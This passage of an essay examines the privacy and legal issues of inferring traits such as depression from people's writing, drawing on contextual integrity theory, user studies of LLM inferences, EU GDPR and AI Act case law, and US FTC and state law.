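The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) explains why "it was public anyway" sounds wrong here. She argues that sharing information preserves privacy as long as it follows the norms of the setting the information belongs to, so privacy is not the same as secrecy. Patients keep their privacy when they tell doctors about their symptoms, but a doctor who told a patient's employer would violate it.

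Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow by five parameters. Here they are for Radar:

| Parameter | Someone reads a tweet | Radar sends an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The writer | The writer |
| Sender | The writer | Samaritans |
| Recipient | Followers and passers-by | A subscriber watching for signs of distress |
| Information type | The words of the tweet | A judgement that the writer may be struggling |
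| Transmission principle | The writer chooses to post | Software sends it without telling the writer |

Four of the five changed. The charity's defence looked only at the words, which stayed the same.

Nissenbaum's 2019 article examines the common assumption among companies that if they hold data legitimately, they are entitled to whatever they can infer from it. Her main example is Target, the American retailer that identified pregnant customers from their shopping. Under that assumption, the loose norms for information about vitamin purchases also cover the inferred pregnancy. She argues that the strict norms for information about pregnancy still apply however the retailer learned of it, and that there may even be a case for stricter rules on shopping data because of what it can reveal. By the same argument, an estimate of depression from someone's posts should follow the norms for health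 information.

Her theory has more trouble with embeddings, although she doesn't discuss them. Its norms apply to types of information, such as a salary or a diagnosis, and she concedes that raw signals such as mouse clicks and GPS coordinates fall outside it because they seem to have no meaning. An embedding is close to such a signal, and an advertiser could use embeddings to sort people without ever recording a trait.

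In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis objects to the theory on practical grounds. Judges who adopted it would first have to find an older setting that resembles the new one, then ask whether a flow of information that breaks the older setting's norms might still serve good ends. Both steps leave a lot of room for argument, and Diamantis expects well-funded companies to win most of those arguments. In a case about ChatGPT, for example, the outcome would depend on whether the court compared it to a doctor, a library or a diary, and OpenAI can afford better lawyers than its users can. Diamantis offers no alternative and grants that every other theory may be worse.

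### Studying public posts

Many researchers think that public posts are fair to study without consent. According to *#TreatmentResistantDepression*, a study of tweets about depression, the British Psychological Society regards Twitter as part of the public domain, where users can expect researchers to use their posts without consent. *Care is not care if it isn't person-centred* treats accepting Twitter's terms at sign-up as consent. Its researchers hid usernames but quoted tweets word for word, so a search could find the writers.

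There are better arguments for using public posts without individual consent than the terms of service, which few people read. Zimmer (2018), who favours contextual integrity as a guide for researchers, warns that a blanket ban on quoting tweets could be paternalistic because it ignores people who crafted a public statement and want credit for it. Asking 50,000 people for permission is also impossible in practice, and requiring it would mostly stop research whose results are group averages.

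The depression researchers took a middle course by paraphrasing each tweet, then searching Twitter for the paraphrase to check that it didn't lead back to the writer. This protects writers from being identified by readers of the paper. It wouldn't protect them in a study that predicts and stores each writer's diagnosis, because the researchers themselves would hold the sensitive information. The case for using public posts freely is therefore much stronger when researchers count or quote posts than when they use them to predict individuals' traits.

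### What users say they accept

Older studies found that people's views on using social media data for research depend on anonymity. *Towards an Ethical Framework for Publishing Twitter Data in Social Research* describes a survey in which three in five respondents knew that the terms of service allowed sharing with third parties. Nearly two thirds still thought that platforms should not share their data for research, though they were less opposed if the data was public and quotations were anonymous. The review *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users* covers a 2016 focus-group study of only 26 Twitter users, mostly young men. They supported monitoring depression across a population if researchers concealed identities, and thought that wrongly labelling an identifiable person as depressed would be stigmatising.

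In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their own chat histories. Each participant picked six inferences that stood out, and the software added those it rated most sensitive, for 215 in total. One participant saw an inference that she might be socially isolated.

Participants were more curious than upset, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest for the 23 inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, averaging 1.7, compared with 3.2 for intrusive ones that people had expected.

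Wrong inferences bothered participants much more often than right ones. Participants rated 166 inferences as accurate and were uncomfortable with 15 of them, or 9%. They rated about 34 as inaccurate and were uncomfortable with 22, roughly two thirds. One inaccurate inference arose when the system took a job advertisement that a participant had pasted into the chat as a description of the participant. The accurate inferences that made participants uncomfortable were about topics such as gender identity and unpublished research.

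Participants' comfort also depended on who would use the inference. Average comfort was 3.75 for ChatGPT improving its own answers, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. Participants reasoned that they had made a deal with the chatbot company and with nobody else. The question named a recipient and a purpose together, so the study can't separate dislike of advertisers from dislike of advertising.

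Eighteen Americans who are very familiar with AI don't represent the public, and Monteiro and colleagues generated the inferences themselves, so nobody knows whether ChatGPT makes the same ones. People's stated views on privacy are also a poor guide to their behavior. In *PrivacySim*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) gave nine language models the background and stated privacy attitudes of 1,000 real people and asked them to predict each person's answers about sharing data. The best model was right 40% of the time, and stated attitudes were often not the most useful predictor. At that accuracy, a company guessing its users' consent from a profile would be wrong more often than right.

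### Personal data in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This definition includes opinions. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. A stored note that a user is probably depressed, or probably 16, is therefore personal data, even if it is wrong.

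If a company stores embeddings next to user accounts, they relate to identifiable people and the GDPR applies. It is less clear whether the GDPR applies to a database host that receives only embeddings and random codes. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), an EU banking authority had passed people's written comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The EU Court of Justice held that a comment always relates to the person whose view it expresses, but that coded comments are personal data for the recipient only if the recipient could reasonably identify the writer.

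A database host with no list matching codes to names could try to rely on this. But the test considers the means somebody is reasonably likely to use, including their cost. Embedding inversion can recover names from short texts at modest cost, so the host's argument looks weak for those. It is stronger for long documents, which nobody has reconstructed well from their embeddings.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of the *SRB* test to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. Information would not count as personal for an organisation that can't reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The EU's data protection authorities urged legislators in February 2026 to reject the change. The proposal has no legal force unless the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

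### Traits that get extra protection

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special-category data unless an exception applies. These categories include health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, but not age, gender or personality. Depression, as health data, therefore gets stricter protection than the ordinary protection given to age and gender, although it is harder to infer from text.

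In case C-184/20 (2022), the Court decided that data can belong to a special category indirectly. Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. Names aren't on the Article 9 list, but the Court held that these were special-category data because readers could deduce sexual orientation from them.

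In *Meta Platforms* (2023), the Court held that Article 9's prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even though the buyer may be ordering for someone else. So a company can't avoid Article 9 by arguing that its depression estimates are often wrong.

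Read literally, these rulings are too broad. A good model could guess at someone's politics or health from almost any year of their writing, so every email provider would be processing special-category data. A narrower reading is that Article 9 applies once somebody makes the inference or could easily make it from the particular data, as with a partner's name. The Court has not said how accurate or how easy the inference must be. A leaked draft of the Digital Omnibus would have undone C-184/20 by limiting most special categories to data that directly reveals the trait, but the Commission dropped this change before publishing its proposal.

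### Consent and automated decisions

A company that wants to infer depression in the EU will usually need explicit consent. That consent must be specific, informed and as easy to withdraw as to give. A general clause about improving the service is not enough. For age or personality, the company may instead be able to rely on its legitimate interests if these outweigh the user's, and the user can object.

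Article 9 also has an exception for data that people have manifestly made public, and Samaritans relied on this argument under the older British law. The Court reads the exception narrowly. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), a man had said at a public event that he was gay, and the Court held that this did not entitle Facebook to process other data about his sexual orientation for advertising. Someone who posts openly about a bad week has made that post public, but it would be a stretch to say they have also made public a diagnosis that software later infers from 500 posts.

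The GDPR gives researchers more freedom to reuse personal data. It treats later scientific research as compatible with the original purpose of collection, provided there are safeguards such as pseudonymisation. Reusing the myPersonality posts for new academic studies would fit this rule much better than using them to sell predictions.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, with exceptions that include explicit consent. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that a credit agency's score is itself such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The same reasoning should apply to a firm that sells personality scores to employers who reject everyone below a cutoff. Meta's suicide alerts probably fall outside Article 22 because a person reviews each case, but only if the reviewers overrule the software in practice.

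### The AI Act and plain text

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025. Its wording doesn't specify a type of data, but the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, meaning data from physical or behavioural characteristics. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines also limit the ban to biometric data, so it covers software that infers emotion from how somebody types but not from the content of written text.

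The European Commission reads the EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work as covering only inferences from biometric data. On that reading, the ban covers an employer who scores the mood of staff from their faces but not one who uses their emails. This distinction is strange if the concern is the inference itself. The Commission's reading isn't binding, and the GDPR still applies to the emails. Regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to monitoring by their employer, so the employer would need another legal basis.

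The Act also classes AI for screening job applicants, including text-based systems, as high-risk and imposes duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these duties, in some cases until December 2027.

### The United States

No general US federal privacy law covers inferred traits. The health privacy law HIPAA applies to hospitals, insurers and their contractors, so it usually doesn't cover a chatbot company. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can address some of the cases these laws miss through its power over unfair or deceptive practices.

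A practice is deceptive if a company misleads consumers, for example by breaking a privacy promise. In 2023 the FTC took action against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that had promised confidentiality and then shared customers' email addresses with Facebook and other firms for advertising, which revealed that those customers had been looking for therapy. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million. However, a company can avoid deception by disclosing its inferences in a privacy policy, even if few people read it. The FTC would then have to prove unfairness, which requires a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. A slightly better-targeted advertisement would be unlikely to meet that test.

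FTC orders can also cover models. The agency's 2019 settlement with Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's former chief executive required them to delete the Facebook data and any work derived from it, which closes the gap exposed by Kogan's account of the SCL proposal. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly sought documents including privacy policies (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). There is no public sign that trait inference is part of the inquiry.

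Some states go further, including Washington, whose My Health My Data Act (2023) defines consumer health data to include health information derived from non-health information, and explicitly mentions inferred data and machine learning. A company needs consent to collect such data beyond what a requested service requires, and a separate signed authorisation to sell it. Consumers can sue. The Act applies once a company uses ordinary data to link a person to a health condition, which settles the question that C-184/20 leaves open. But it excludes people acting as employees and information that the consumer has made public, so it might not have covered Radar.

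Under California's privacy law, personal information includes inferences that a company uses to build a consumer profile, such as inferences about psychological trends. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers who ask for their data are entitled to see these inferences.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* that European law protects inferences less than the data people provide, although inferences often matter more to them. People can correct a record only if they can show it is wrong, and nobody can disprove a prediction that they will become depressed. The right to take data to another service covers only data the person provided. In *YS and Others* (2014), the EU Court of Justice also held that officials' legal analysis of a residence application was not itself personal data, and that data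 protection law is not a means of checking whether officials decide correctly.

"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) proposes a new right covering high-risk inferences, which invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge the inference as unreasonable.

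One reply to Wachter and Mittelstadt is that the law already does much of what they propose. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Opinions Can Be Incorrect (In Our Opinion)!*, argue that the GDPR's accuracy principle applies to opinions as well as facts, so people can already contest a badly founded inference. The Court of Justice has since moved in the same direction, holding in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that someone refused a phone contract because of an automated credit score was entitled to an explanation of how the procedure had used their data. But a right to an explanation doesn't forbid the use of a weak method, as Wachter and Mittelstadt want the law to do.

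Solove (2024) argues in *Data Is What Data Does* that, since almost anything can be inferred from ordinary data, lawmakers should regulate harmful uses instead of protecting data by category. This would cover personality, which is not on the Article 9 list even though a personality score can lose someone a job. But harm is hard to prove when people don't know they have been scored.

A right to reasonable inferences would also need a numerical accuracy standard. At its average correlation of 0.37, the model trained on job interviews puts about 62% of applicants on the correct side of the median. An employer could truthfully call the method statistically reliable, because it beats chance in every large sample, even though it misplaces about 38% of applicants. Wachter and Mittelstadt leave regulators and courts to set the standard for each sector. That is sensible, since a police visit requires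 a lower error rate than an advertisement does, but until they set those standards, the right would depend on what each judge finds reasonable.
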